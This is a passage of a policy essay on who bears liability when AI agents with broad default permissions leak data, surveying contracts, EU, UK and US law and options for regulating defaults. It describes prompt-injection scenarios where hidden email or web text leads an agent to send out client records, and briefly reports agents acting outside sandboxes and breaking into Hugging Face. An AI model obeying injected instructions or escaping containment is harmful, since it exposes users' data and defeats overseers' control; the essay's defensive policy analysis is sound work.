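Anthropic uses similar methods. Its *Service Specific Terms* offer test versions of its products "as-is", limit its liability for them and exclude any obligation to indemnify customers (cover the cost of claims that others bring against them). Commercial terms from May 2026, quoted by ConductAtlas, require business customers to indemnify Anthropic against claims about the data they provide or about prohibited uses. ConductAtlas also records that consumers promise they have all the permissions Claude needs to act for them.

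These terms are typical of the industry. The Loyal Agents project examined four consumer AI products and classified all four as "implicit risk allocation". Their terms made users responsible for tasks such as checking the results, while the companies accepted no duties of care or loyalty in return, and paying for a subscription changed little.

Software companies have long disclaimed responsibility in this way. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that manufacturers of physical products used similar disclaimers until courts rejected them. Older software contracts fit agents especially poorly. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that businesses still use contracts written for passive, predictable software that people control.

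Vendors have a reasonable argument for some of these terms. They can't supervise every task, and a company charging a small monthly fee can't insure every transaction its customers make. Herbosch also argues that making informed users responsible for misuse encourages developers to release useful but imperfect tools.

But a requirement to set "appropriate limits" is fair only if the product offers suitable limits and the user can understand them. Michael and Roesner found no way in the app to withdraw Cowork's access to a folder. A customer who keeps the vendor's default also hasn't made the same decision as one who deliberately weakens it, even if the contract treats them alike.

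Contracts can't settle the claims of people who never signed them. If an agent leaks a patient's records, the patient isn't bound by the hospital's agreement with the vendor. But if the patient wins a claim against the vendor, an indemnity in that agreement might let the vendor recover the money from the hospital. The vendor would then have less reason to fix the default that caused the leak.

### An accounting firm leaks its clients' records

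Suppose a small accounting firm buys an agent to answer routine emails. One company makes the product, and another developed its model. By default, the agent can read incoming email, send replies without approval and open a folder of standard forms.

Staff complain that the agent can't answer questions about particular clients, so the firm's administrator gives it access to the shared drive, which holds every client's tax records. The product shows a general warning that AI can make mistakes but doesn't mention that instructions in a stranger's email could cause the agent to send those records out.

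A month later, an email with hidden instructions arrives. The agent attaches 300 clients' records to its reply and sends them to the attacker.

The original default contained two parts of Willison's dangerous combination, strangers' text and a way to send information out. The firm added the third, private data. A sensible division of duties would be:

| Matter | Main responsibility | What a careful company would have done |
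|---|---|---|
| Original default | Platform provider | Required approval for emails with attachments |
| Warning | Platform provider | Explained the danger when the administrator widened access, and offered a narrower choice |
| Change to file access | Accounting firm | Opened only the client folder needed for each task, or turned on approval for sending |
| Model's weakness | Model developer | Tested for prompt injection and told the platform provider how often attacks succeeded |
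| Logs | Platform provider to create them; accounting firm to keep and review them | Recorded the email, the files opened, the message sent and every change to the settings |

The clients would probably turn first to the firm, because they trusted it with their records and may not know who made the agent. Requiring them to identify the faulty component would be unfair. The firm should compensate them and then be able to recover part of the cost from the platform provider, whose warning omitted the main danger and whose default let the agent send attachments without approval. The firm should still bear a substantial share, because it gave the agent access to all its clients' records when it could have opened one folder at a time.

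The model developer's share of responsibility depends on what it knew and disclosed. A single successful attack doesn't show that the developer was careless, since no developer can yet prevent every attack.

Nobody should assign a share of the fault to the agent, because it has no money to pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to reassign an AI system's share of the fault to people and companies. In a case about a leaked manuscript, some first assigned 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user, 10% to the victim and 15% to the AI itself. If the leak caused a $100,000 loss, the victim could recover $90,000 if the company absorbed the AI's share, but only $75,000 if she absorbed it herself. In the accounting case, blaming "the AI" could similarly take money from clients who had done nothing wrong.

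### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the story would move responsibility from one company to another.

| What changes | Who should bear more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The product could read the whole client drive from the start | Platform provider | The firm never chose the dangerous access |
| The warning described this attack and offered a safer setting | Accounting firm | It understood the risk and had a practical alternative |
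| The only choices were "forms folder" and "all files" | Platform provider | The firm couldn't give the agent the limited access it needed |
| An update turned off approval for sending without notice | Platform provider | It weakened a protection the firm was relying on |
| The model developer hid test results showing a serious weakness | Model developer | The other companies couldn't plan for a danger it had concealed |
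| The firm installed an open-source agent itself | Accounting firm | It took over the platform provider's choices |
| An employee told the agent to send the records | Accounting firm | The agent did what an authorised person asked |

The warning deserves the closest scrutiny because vendors can write one with little effort. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the results themselves. The case concerned false statements rather than agents, but a vendor would be unwise to assume that a general reminder about AI's mistakes shifts responsibility for a dangerous permission.

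A firm can act on a warning about the agent's access to email and files. If the vendor doesn't give that warning, the firm may have a claim against the vendor. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts disputes in which deployers accuse vendors of failing to warn them about the foreseeable risks of autonomous agents. It also suggests that courts may examine how carefully a company selected its vendor, so the firm should keep a record of the tests it ran before buying.

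The firm's size also matters. A large bank with a security department can reasonably be expected to understand a technical warning and test the new setting, but a sole tax practitioner may know very little about prompt injection. The platform provider should therefore offer small firms a safer default or explain the risk to them more plainly, even if its contract is the same for everyone.

Without logs, nobody may be able to show which of these stories is true. In a simulated crisis that Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran for senior executives, the records were too sparse to show what an agent had done, and the vendor contracts didn't specify who would answer for its mistakes. Srinivasan (2026) argues that policymakers should require traceable records before serious harm forces courts to improvise.

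If the platform provider never built adequate logs, it should have to prove that its default and warning weren't to blame for the leak. If the firm deleted the logs or turned logging off, it should have to prove that its own change didn't cause the leak. Otherwise, a company could improve its chances in court by keeping worse records.

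## Applying existing law to a default setting

No law in the EU, the UK or the US lists the folders that an AI agent may read when someone first opens it. But a company whose agent exposes too much data can break laws on product security, personal data or consumer protection. Whether it has broken one depends on where the agent runs, who uses it and what harm results.

Suppose a company, the platform provider, sells an agent that runs on laptops and uses a language model rented from another company. By default, the agent can read the whole home folder, which holds the user's documents, photographs and often saved login keys, and can contact any internet address without asking. A freelance translator buys the agent for her own laptop, and a recruitment agency installs it for its staff. Hidden text on a web page then leads the agent to upload files from both customers' home folders to a stranger.

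### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to regulating this default. It covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware or software that can connect to a device or a network. The Act's first annex, as reproduced by the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to supply these products "with a secure by default configuration". It also requires them to limit the points where an attacker could get in and to process only the data the product needs for its intended purpose.

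The Act requires each manufacturer to assess the risks of its own product and choose protections to match, but doesn't specify which configurations are secure. A regulator could argue that the laptop agent doesn't meet this requirement, because it reads web pages written by strangers and an attacker could use its open network access to send out stolen files. The company could reply that people buy the agent to work on any file they have, and that an automatic reviewer checks uploads. This reply is reasonable for documents but weak for login keys, which the agent rarely needs to read. The company would also have to show that its reviewer catches enough attacks.

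The Act requires that users be able to reset the product to its original state. That could help with an app like Claude Cowork, which offered no other way to withdraw access. But a full reset is a clumsy way to withdraw one permission, and the Act doesn't clearly require a more precise one.

A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a less secure configuration only for a tailor-made product. The recruitment agency bought the standard version, so a contract clause would not release the platform provider from the requirement.

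The duty falls on the manufacturer. Under the definition given by Springlex, this includes a company that has someone else design or develop the product. A platform provider therefore can't avoid the Act by hiring a contractor to write the agent. The recruitment agency has no duty under the Act, because it only uses the product.

None of this applies yet. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, but the other requirements start on 11 December 2027. A product on the market by then has to meet them only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards. Routine security fixes don't normally count as substantial modifications, but an update that let the agent make payments might.

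The reporting duty covers older products too. A manufacturer must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A default that lets attackers steal files through a web page arguably fits that definition, even if the code works as intended. A company that knew of such thefts and didn't report them would risk breaching the duty.

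From December 2027, breaking the main security requirements can cost a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Does the Act reach an agent in the cloud?

The Act covers a product together with its "remote data processing", the work that the product relies on distant computers to do. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission's guidance treats cloud computing as a typical example. The Act itself also requires that the manufacturer designed the remote software or took responsibility for its design, and that the product would lose one of its functions without that software.

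Muse probably meets both conditions. People download an app, and the agent does its work on a virtual machine that Meta runs. Without that machine, the app would be of little use.

An agent that people use only through a website is a much harder case, because the customer may never receive a product that the remote processing could be part of. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025), written on behalf of the technology industry, argued that the Act should cover cloud services only when they form part of a product. The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*. But Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission publishes implementation guidance* notes that the guidance isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the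 question.

Two companies whose agents have the same access to someone's mailbox could therefore have different legal duties because one agent comes with an app. That distinction makes little sense to the mailbox's owner, although cloud companies have some security duties under other EU laws.

The rented model raises a similar problem because another company designed it and runs it on its own servers, so it may not count as part of the platform provider's remote processing. The platform provider must still take care that components from other companies don't make its own product insecure. A model that its developer sells as downloadable software might be a product in its own right.

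CMS describes three tiers of products, with stricter obligations in the higher tiers. Web browsers are in a higher tier than ordinary software, so the maker of an agent sold mainly as a browser, such as Perplexity's Comet, may need an outside assessment unless it follows recognised standards in full.

### Data protection by default

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to this default, and the UK has a version with nearly the same wording. Article 25 requires measures to ensure that "by default, only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose" are processed.

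The phrase "each specific purpose" is hard to reconcile with an agent that can read everything. If the translator asks for help with one letter, the agent doesn't need her medical records. The GDPR also requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate", and a company that describes its purpose as helping with anything on the laptop has specified almost nothing.

A better defence is that the agent has processed only the files it opened, not all the files it could have opened. Article 25 also offers an answer to this, because its duty covers the "accessibility" of personal data. It is uncertain how courts would apply that word to permissions the agent has not used. The defence no longer works for a file once the agent opens it and sends its contents to a model.

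Network access matters mainly under Article 32, which requires security appropriate to the risk. A company could hardly call open access appropriate if it knew that malicious web pages could cause its agent to upload private files.

Article 25 binds the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The recruitment agency is the controller of job applicants' files, even though it didn't choose the agent's default. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, tells controllers to check the software they buy and switch off functions that don't suit their purposes. The agency should therefore have narrowed the default access before giving the agent to staff.

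The platform provider may be only a "processor", a company that handles data on the agency's instructions. A processor has its own security duties, but Article 25 doesn't bind it directly.

The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it would not apply to the translator if she used the agent only to sort family photographs. But her home folder also contains clients' documents, and she is the controller of any personal data in them. The exemption never covers the company behind the agent, which is also a controller if it decides how her files reach the model and how long to keep them.

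A platform provider could escape Article 25 by running the model entirely on the laptop and receiving none of the data. The GDPR only encourages the makers of such software to design it with data protection in mind. Local processing may well be better for privacy, but a stranger could still steal files through the open network connection. The Cyber Resilience Act will help close this gap in the EU, because it binds a product's manufacturer whether or not it receives any data.

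A company that breaches Article 25 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits double if it also breaks a basic GDPR principle, such as the rule against using more data than necessary. Regulators have used these powers against defaults. In 2022 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million under Article 25 after outsiders used Facebook's search and contact tools to collect data on hundreds of millions of people. A year later it fined TikTok €345 million, partly because children's accounts had been public by default.

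Those cases concerned products that exposed information to many people, unlike an agent that leaks one user's files only when an attack succeeds. But the cases show that a regulator can treat a default as the breach without blaming users for not changing it.

### The AI Act applies mainly to high-risk uses

Little in the EU's AI Act applies to the laptop agent. The Act's main duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those intended for choosing job candidates, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. A general agent that translates letters and tidies folders isn't high-risk, and the Act doesn't specify which files it may read.

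The recruitment agency could change this by using the agent to rank applicants. If the platform provider never intended that use, the Act treats the agency as the "provider" of a high-risk system. The agency then takes on most of the duties that normally belong to the system's maker, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

One of these duties requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use". An applicant who hides instructions in a CV is making such an attempt, so this duty would make the agent's defaults very hard to justify. The agency would need to limit what the agent could do after reading a CV, but it might lack the technical knowledge or the settings to do so.

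If the platform company itself advertises the agent for recruitment, that company is the provider and the agency is an ordinary deployer. The agency would then have to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A provider or deployer that breaks them will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

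Model developers have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. They must document their models, and those with the most powerful models must also test them against attacks and reduce serious risks. A developer could meet all these duties and still sell access to its model to a company that lets its agent read every file on a user's laptop.

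### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including software used over the internet, so a cloud-only agent is less likely to fall outside this directive than outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A default setting is relevant to all three, especially since a company can expect most people not to change it.

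Several other rules help the claimant. A company can't exclude liability through its terms of service, though many AI companies try to. If its product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, the court will presume that the product was defective. From December 2027, those rules could include the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement for secure defaults. A company also doesn't owe less because a criminal exploited the defect, for example through a web page.

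But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage: death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Suppose the stranger does one of the following after the attack:

| What the stranger does | Can the translator claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Copies her tax return | No; the leak alone doesn't destroy or corrupt her data |
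| Uses her leaked login keys to delete family photographs | Probably, if the default was a defect and she can prove the link |
| Deletes translations she made for clients | No; this is professional data |
| Uses her leaked bank login to steal money | No; this is a purely financial loss |

The directive doesn't cover most of the harm that would come from letting an agent read everything and contact any address by default, because the most likely result is a leak. It would be much more useful against an agent that could delete files. The recruitment agency can't claim at all, because only individuals have that right.

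The GDPR gives the translator a better claim for the leak. Article 82 lets people seek compensation for financial and non-financial harm from a breach of the regulation, and people named in the stolen files can use it too. Claimants would have to show that a company had broken the GDPR, which is more than the directive would require.

The platform provider is the main target under the directive. The model developer may also be liable if its model was a defective component. A deployer is liable only if it substantially modifies the product, and changing a setting the manufacturer provided does not count. Open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The directive imposes no fines and does not cap compensation.

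### The UK relies on laws it already has

The UK has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act for ordinary software. Its password rules cover connected devices, and its older product liability law doesn't clearly treat downloaded software as a product. Regulators rely on other existing rules instead.

DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) introduces a joint statement to this effect, published on 30 October by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the FCA, the ICO (the data protection regulator) and Ofcom (the communications regulator). According to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, the trade publication CIO quoted the statement as saying that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

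The four regulators followed this with a letter, which DRCF (2026) published on 16 November. They addressed it to ministers, but many of its warnings are for companies. KBY Technologies drew on two other published accounts to summarise what the regulators expect. Before launch, companies must meet their legal obligations and put safeguards in place against three risks:

- fraud and scams
- sharing personal data in ways that users would not expect
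- misleading recommendations, decisions or information.

Users must also remain in control and understand the particular risks of agents. Companies must assess product changes against the same requirements, so a platform provider that loosened a default in an update would need to review the risks again. Banks and telecoms companies still have obligations to customers who use agents.

The laptop agent does not seem to address the second risk adequately. Someone who asks for help with a letter would not expect the agent to be able to send her medical records to any website. But the regulators did not say which permissions an agent should start with, so a platform provider could claim that users are in control because they can change the setting.

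Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes the letter's further criticism that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". He thinks the government has been slower than the regulators, because no senior figure has published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens. He argues that if ministers wait, technology companies will shape the rules for them. This matters for defaults because a mistaken benefits claim can be harder to correct than a mistaken purchase.

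The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is more specific, but it is for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. The CMA expects businesses to test an agent before using it, have people check its work, and fix problems quickly. It also tells them to consider what data the agent will need, which is the closest the guidance comes to the principle of least privilege.

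If a shop used the laptop agent to answer refund requests and the agent wrongly refused one, the shop couldn't blame the platform provider. But the guidance doesn't cover network access or folders, so the shop could follow all its advice on refunds and still leave the dangerous default in place.

Consumer law also binds companies that sell agents to the public, mainly by requiring fair terms and banning misleading claims. On the day Muse launched in the UK, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said that the law applies to AI products (Faisal, 2026, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*). Meta had already made its terms fairer after talking to the CMA. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law and may make it compensate customers.

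At the same time, the CMA advised consumers to review what an agent may do without their approval. The advice is good, but few people will follow it.

Data protection law gives British regulators their most direct power over the initial setting. Breaching Article 25 of the UK GDPR can bring a fine of up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold says that privacy must be built into consumer agents "from the outset". He also says that any organisation "developing or deploying" agents must follow the law, which does not limit responsibility to one company.

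Meta has agreed to report voluntarily to the ICO on Muse. These reports could reveal a bad default sooner than complaints would, but they depend on Meta's cooperation. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten AI developers had changed their data practices by October after the ICO's earlier work. Richard Nevinson of the ICO warned companies that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

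The regulators may already have influenced what Muse can access. Faisal reports that the British version launched without the US version's ability to read bank balances and investments. Meta said it would connect Muse to UK banking services only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed. Albu notes, in describing the FCA's expectations, that an agent that gains such powers later may need authorisation it didn't need at launch.

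### Unfair and deceptive defaults in the US

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by most businesses.

A company acts deceptively if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. If the platform provider advertised that the agent sees only what the user shares with it, the default would make that claim false. Broader claims are harder to judge. According to Faisal, Meta insists that Muse users are "in control at every step", and a regulator would have to decide what control a reasonable user expects from those words. A company that says nothing about access faces less legal risk, unless the omission is itself misleading.

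The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair even if the company said nothing misleading about it. The agency must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Stolen tax returns and login keys could easily count as substantial injury. On the second part, the company would probably argue that the translator could have avoided the injury by limiting the agent's access in the settings menu. But she could reasonably have done so only if she knew about the danger and could find the setting. For the third part, the FTC would have to compare the default with a realistic alternative, such as asking the user to choose a folder first. If the alternative kept most of the benefit and prevented most of the harm, open access would be hard to defend.

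The FTC has used this theory before. In 2011 it sued FrostWire, whose Android app by default shared photographs, videos and other files already on the phone with strangers. The FTC called the default unfair, and the company settled. In 2016 the FTC settled with the computer maker Asus over its home routers. That case was partly about a storage feature whose default setting gave anyone on the internet access to the owner's files.

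Neither settlement is a court ruling. Both products also exposed files during normal use, while the laptop agent exposes them only when somebody attacks it. Still, the cases show that the FTC can object to a setting the user was free to change.

A first breach of Section 5 usually leads to an order to change the product, often with years of monitoring, but no fine. Breaking that order can cost a company more than $50,000 per violation. The deterrent is therefore much weaker than in Europe for a company that isn't already under an order.

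### The FTC chairman's two positions

Both sides can cite FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers can't avoid. He warned against punishing a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in 2025, after he became chairman.

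Ferguson's tone was different at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports that he still saw no need for new laws but rejected the idea that a company can blame its agent. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?"

The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Ferguson's Rytr dissent concerned customers who might use a writing tool to deceive people, while his later remarks concerned harm that a company's own agents cause. The laptop agent falls between these cases because the platform provider chose the default, but a stranger's hidden text triggered the theft. The provider could cite the dissent to argue that it shouldn't be liable for someone else's crime, and the FTC could reply that the provider's default setting gave the stranger access to the files.

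Comparing the agent to a tool also doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the theft. Taken literally, the comparison implies that the person who gave the instruction is responsible. The translator asked only for help with a letter, and only the stranger told the agent to upload her files.

Recent events may make the FTC less patient. Zweifel-Keegan describes a formal FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data, and cases where agents acted outside their sandboxes. In one such case, OpenAI had not properly contained its agents, and they broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

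Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses will in practice need logs of who authorised a task, which permissions they granted and what limits applied. This is his prediction, not an FTC rule, but keeping such logs is a sensible precaution.

Hacking laws are less useful when a company sets a default carelessly. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in late September that these laws don't extend easily to agents, partly because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access. A company that left its agent's network access open by mistake may not have intended to enter anyone's computer.

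### State laws

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI itself caused the harm (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). This could apply to the platform provider, the model developer and the recruitment agency.

AB 316 stops companies from blaming the software, but it doesn't specify what an agent may access and creates no penalty of its own. A claimant still has to show that one of the companies was legally at fault, and each company can argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that another company caused it.

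Maryland's privacy law comes closer to regulating the default. Since April 2026, it has limited companies above a certain size to collecting the personal data "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product or service that the consumer requested. A company would probably break this rule if its agent sent a user's whole home folder to the company's servers when the user had asked for help with one letter. But if the agent could read the folder and never did, the company may have collected nothing. The state's attorney general can seek up to $10,000 per violation.

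State laws on negligence and defective products could also apply. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says claimants may argue that an agent had a defective design or too few safeguards. Florida's attorney general has already made this kind of argument in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

A case against the HR software company Workday suggests that suppliers may also be directly liable for some uses of their products. A court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. If the recruitment agency's AI agent ranked applicants unfairly, the platform provider might face a claim alongside the agency. But that claim would concern how the AI agent treated applicants, not its access to the home folder.

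### What the platform provider could pay

The next table uses a company with €1 billion in annual turnover. These are maximums, and regulators normally set lower fines.

| Law | Does it apply to this default now? | Maximum penalty | For this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | From 11 December 2027, apart from reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | €25 million |
| GDPR Article 25 | Yes | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €20 million |
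| AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027, for uses such as recruitment | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €30 million |
| Product Liability Directive | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Compensation, with no cap | Depends on the harm |
| UK consumer law | Yes, if the company treats consumers unfairly or misleads them | 10% of turnover | €100 million |
| FTC Act | Yes, if the default is unfair or the company misleads people about it | Usually no fine for a first breach | Cost of complying with an order |

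The fixed maximum fines may be a greater risk for small companies. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a start-up with €5 million in annual turnover could face a fine of up to €15 million, three times its turnover, although regulators must keep fines proportionate.

The largest penalty in the table comes from a law with no specific rule on an agent's starting access. The law with the clearest rule on secure defaults doesn't fully apply for another year. Until then, a regulator who objects to the default itself has the strongest case under the GDPR, provided the agent handles personal data and the company is a controller.

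### Who must act

| Law | Platform provider | Deployer | Model developer | Where it binds nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Must ship a secure default from December 2027 | No duty as a user of the product | Possibly, if it sells a downloadable model | Possibly agents available only through a website; non-commercial open-source projects |
| GDPR Article 25, EU and UK | Bound when it decides how to use people's data | Bound for the personal data it controls | Bound only if it decides how to use the data | A private individual's files that never leave the laptop in normal use |
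| AI Act, high-risk duties | Bound if it sells the agent for a high-risk use | Has its own duties, and may take on the provider's | Has separate duties for the model | The starting access of a general office or personal agent |
| Product Liability Directive | Pays for harm from a defective product | Liable only after substantially modifying the product | May pay if its model was a defective component | Leaks that cause only financial loss or loss of privacy; harm to businesses |
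| UK consumer law | Bound when it sells to consumers | Bound when its agent deals with consumers | Bound only if it also deals with consumers | Sales to businesses, in most cases |
| FTC Act | Bound by the bans on unfair and deceptive practices | Bound for its own treatment of consumers | Bound for its own claims and practices | Defaults that mislead nobody and whose harm users could reasonably avoid |
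| California's AB 316 | Can't blame the AI | Can't blame the AI | Can't blame the AI | The choice of default, since it sets no standard for one |

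## Choosing and testing a rule on defaults

A regulator who objects to the laptop agent's open access has to rely on laws that don't mention an agent's default permissions. A government could instead write a rule about defaults. It would need to choose a legal instrument, word the rule so that companies can't easily get around it, and check whether products comply.

### Seven instruments

**Voluntary guidance** is quick to publish, and governments have used it more than any other approach to agents. The Australian-led guidance came out in May 2026, and in July the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) addressed the risks to critical infrastructure and defence. Companies can ignore such advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of its AI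 security suggestions as apply to them.

But guidance can become more binding over time. The law firm Pillsbury says that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and what buyers demand. Australia went further with connected devices. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* reports that since 4 March 2026, manufacturers there have had to meet rules based on the voluntary European standard EN 303 645.

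**Published disclosure** would require a vendor to list what each version of its agent can read, change, send and spend by default. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's first compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of its agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people affected. A regulator could make vendors publish part of that inventory. Few users would read it, just as few read Android's permission lists. But journalists, corporate buyers and testers would, and a dated archive would show when an update had loosened a default.

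**A short list of banned defaults** would work like the password laws. It could include unconfirmed purchases and permanent deletion without an undo period. Genasci Smith and colleagues want a much broader privacy law that limits an agent's access to what the user's instruction requires. Compliance with a list is easy to check, but vendors may settle on the worst default it still allows. The regulator can add to the list or back it up with a broader duty.

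**A general duty to ship securely** covers defaults that nobody thought to ban. The Cyber Resilience Act will impose one in the EU from December 2027. Technology firms told the UK's digital regulators that they preferred broad duties (DRCF, 2026). They wanted regulators to judge what a system does and how much autonomy it has, instead of applying one rulebook to everything called an agent. The firms have an interest in flexible rules, but an agent that books meetings needs different limits from one that moves money. Under such a duty, however, a company may learn what "secure" means only after an incident. Regulators can reduce that uncertainty by publishing examples, as the FCA has begun to do.

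**Liability that depends on who chose the setting** would make the platform provider pay for harm from its defaults, and the user or deployer pay for harm from permissions they deliberately added. *Delegation Rights* proposes part of this for agents by making users liable when they knowingly override a required warning. The firms in DRCF's discussions also suggested tiers of liability. A vendor could abuse the rule by getting users to click "Allow Always" on their first day, which would make them liable for every later loss. To prevent this, the law could count a choice only if the product explained what the permission allowed, offered a narrower one, and recorded both the explanation and the offer.

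**A safe harbour** protects firms that meet a recognised standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to some claims over ordinary data breaches if their security programme follows a framework such as NIST's. EU law presumes that a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act if it follows an official standard written for that law. A safe harbour can reward paperwork or protect a practice after attackers have defeated it. To limit these problems, it could depend on test results and expire after two years. It could also shield firms from fines while still letting victims claim compensation.

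**Purchasing terms** let a government refuse to buy agents with dangerous defaults. The UK already requires suppliers to hold a basic security certificate, Cyber Essentials, for some contracts. But a vendor could sell a strict edition to ministries and a loose one to everyone else, much as OpenAI already sets different app defaults for different business plans. To prevent this, the contract could require the protective default in the consumer edition too. Even without that clause, the vendor would have built the safer setting and could offer it to others at little extra cost.

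A short list of banned defaults, backed by a general duty, looks like the best combination. With the list, a small company knows exactly what to avoid, and the duty covers new products. Disclosure would make both easier to enforce. A safe harbour should come later, because no standard is yet specific enough to base one on.

### Technical standards for agents

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Part of the initiative concerns identity, meaning how a service can recognise an agent, link it to a person and limit what it may do.

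In the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe NIST's plan for that work, which is to build working examples from existing standards such as OAuth and publish a practice guide. They ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", a problem that anyone choosing a default also faces.

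The project starts with agents inside companies, where the employer controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Public-facing and individual agents may follow. So the work could help the office manager's employer, but it doesn't yet cover someone using Muse at home.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* criticised early agent products for putting features before security. The post describes bad habits: people share passwords with agents, developers give agents long-lived tokens with broad access (like the one behind the PocketOS deletion), and agents run under the user's own account on a laptop. NIST recommends narrow tokens that expire quickly, and it also warns about prompt fatigue. It reports broad agreement that the secure option has to be the easy one for consumers, which is a good argument for protective defaults.

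Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. By then, NIST (2026) had finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. That advice could limit the damage from a stolen credential, but it leaves open whether an agent should have the credential at all.

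NIST's most specific rules on access will probably come from its "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses. NIST hoped to publish the first draft early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. The only draft text available was an outline for predictive AI. The title reflects an executive order of 29 September that requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

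NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) comes closer to a default. It advises developers to apply least privilege, to restrict agents to a strict list of permitted network addresses where possible, and to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

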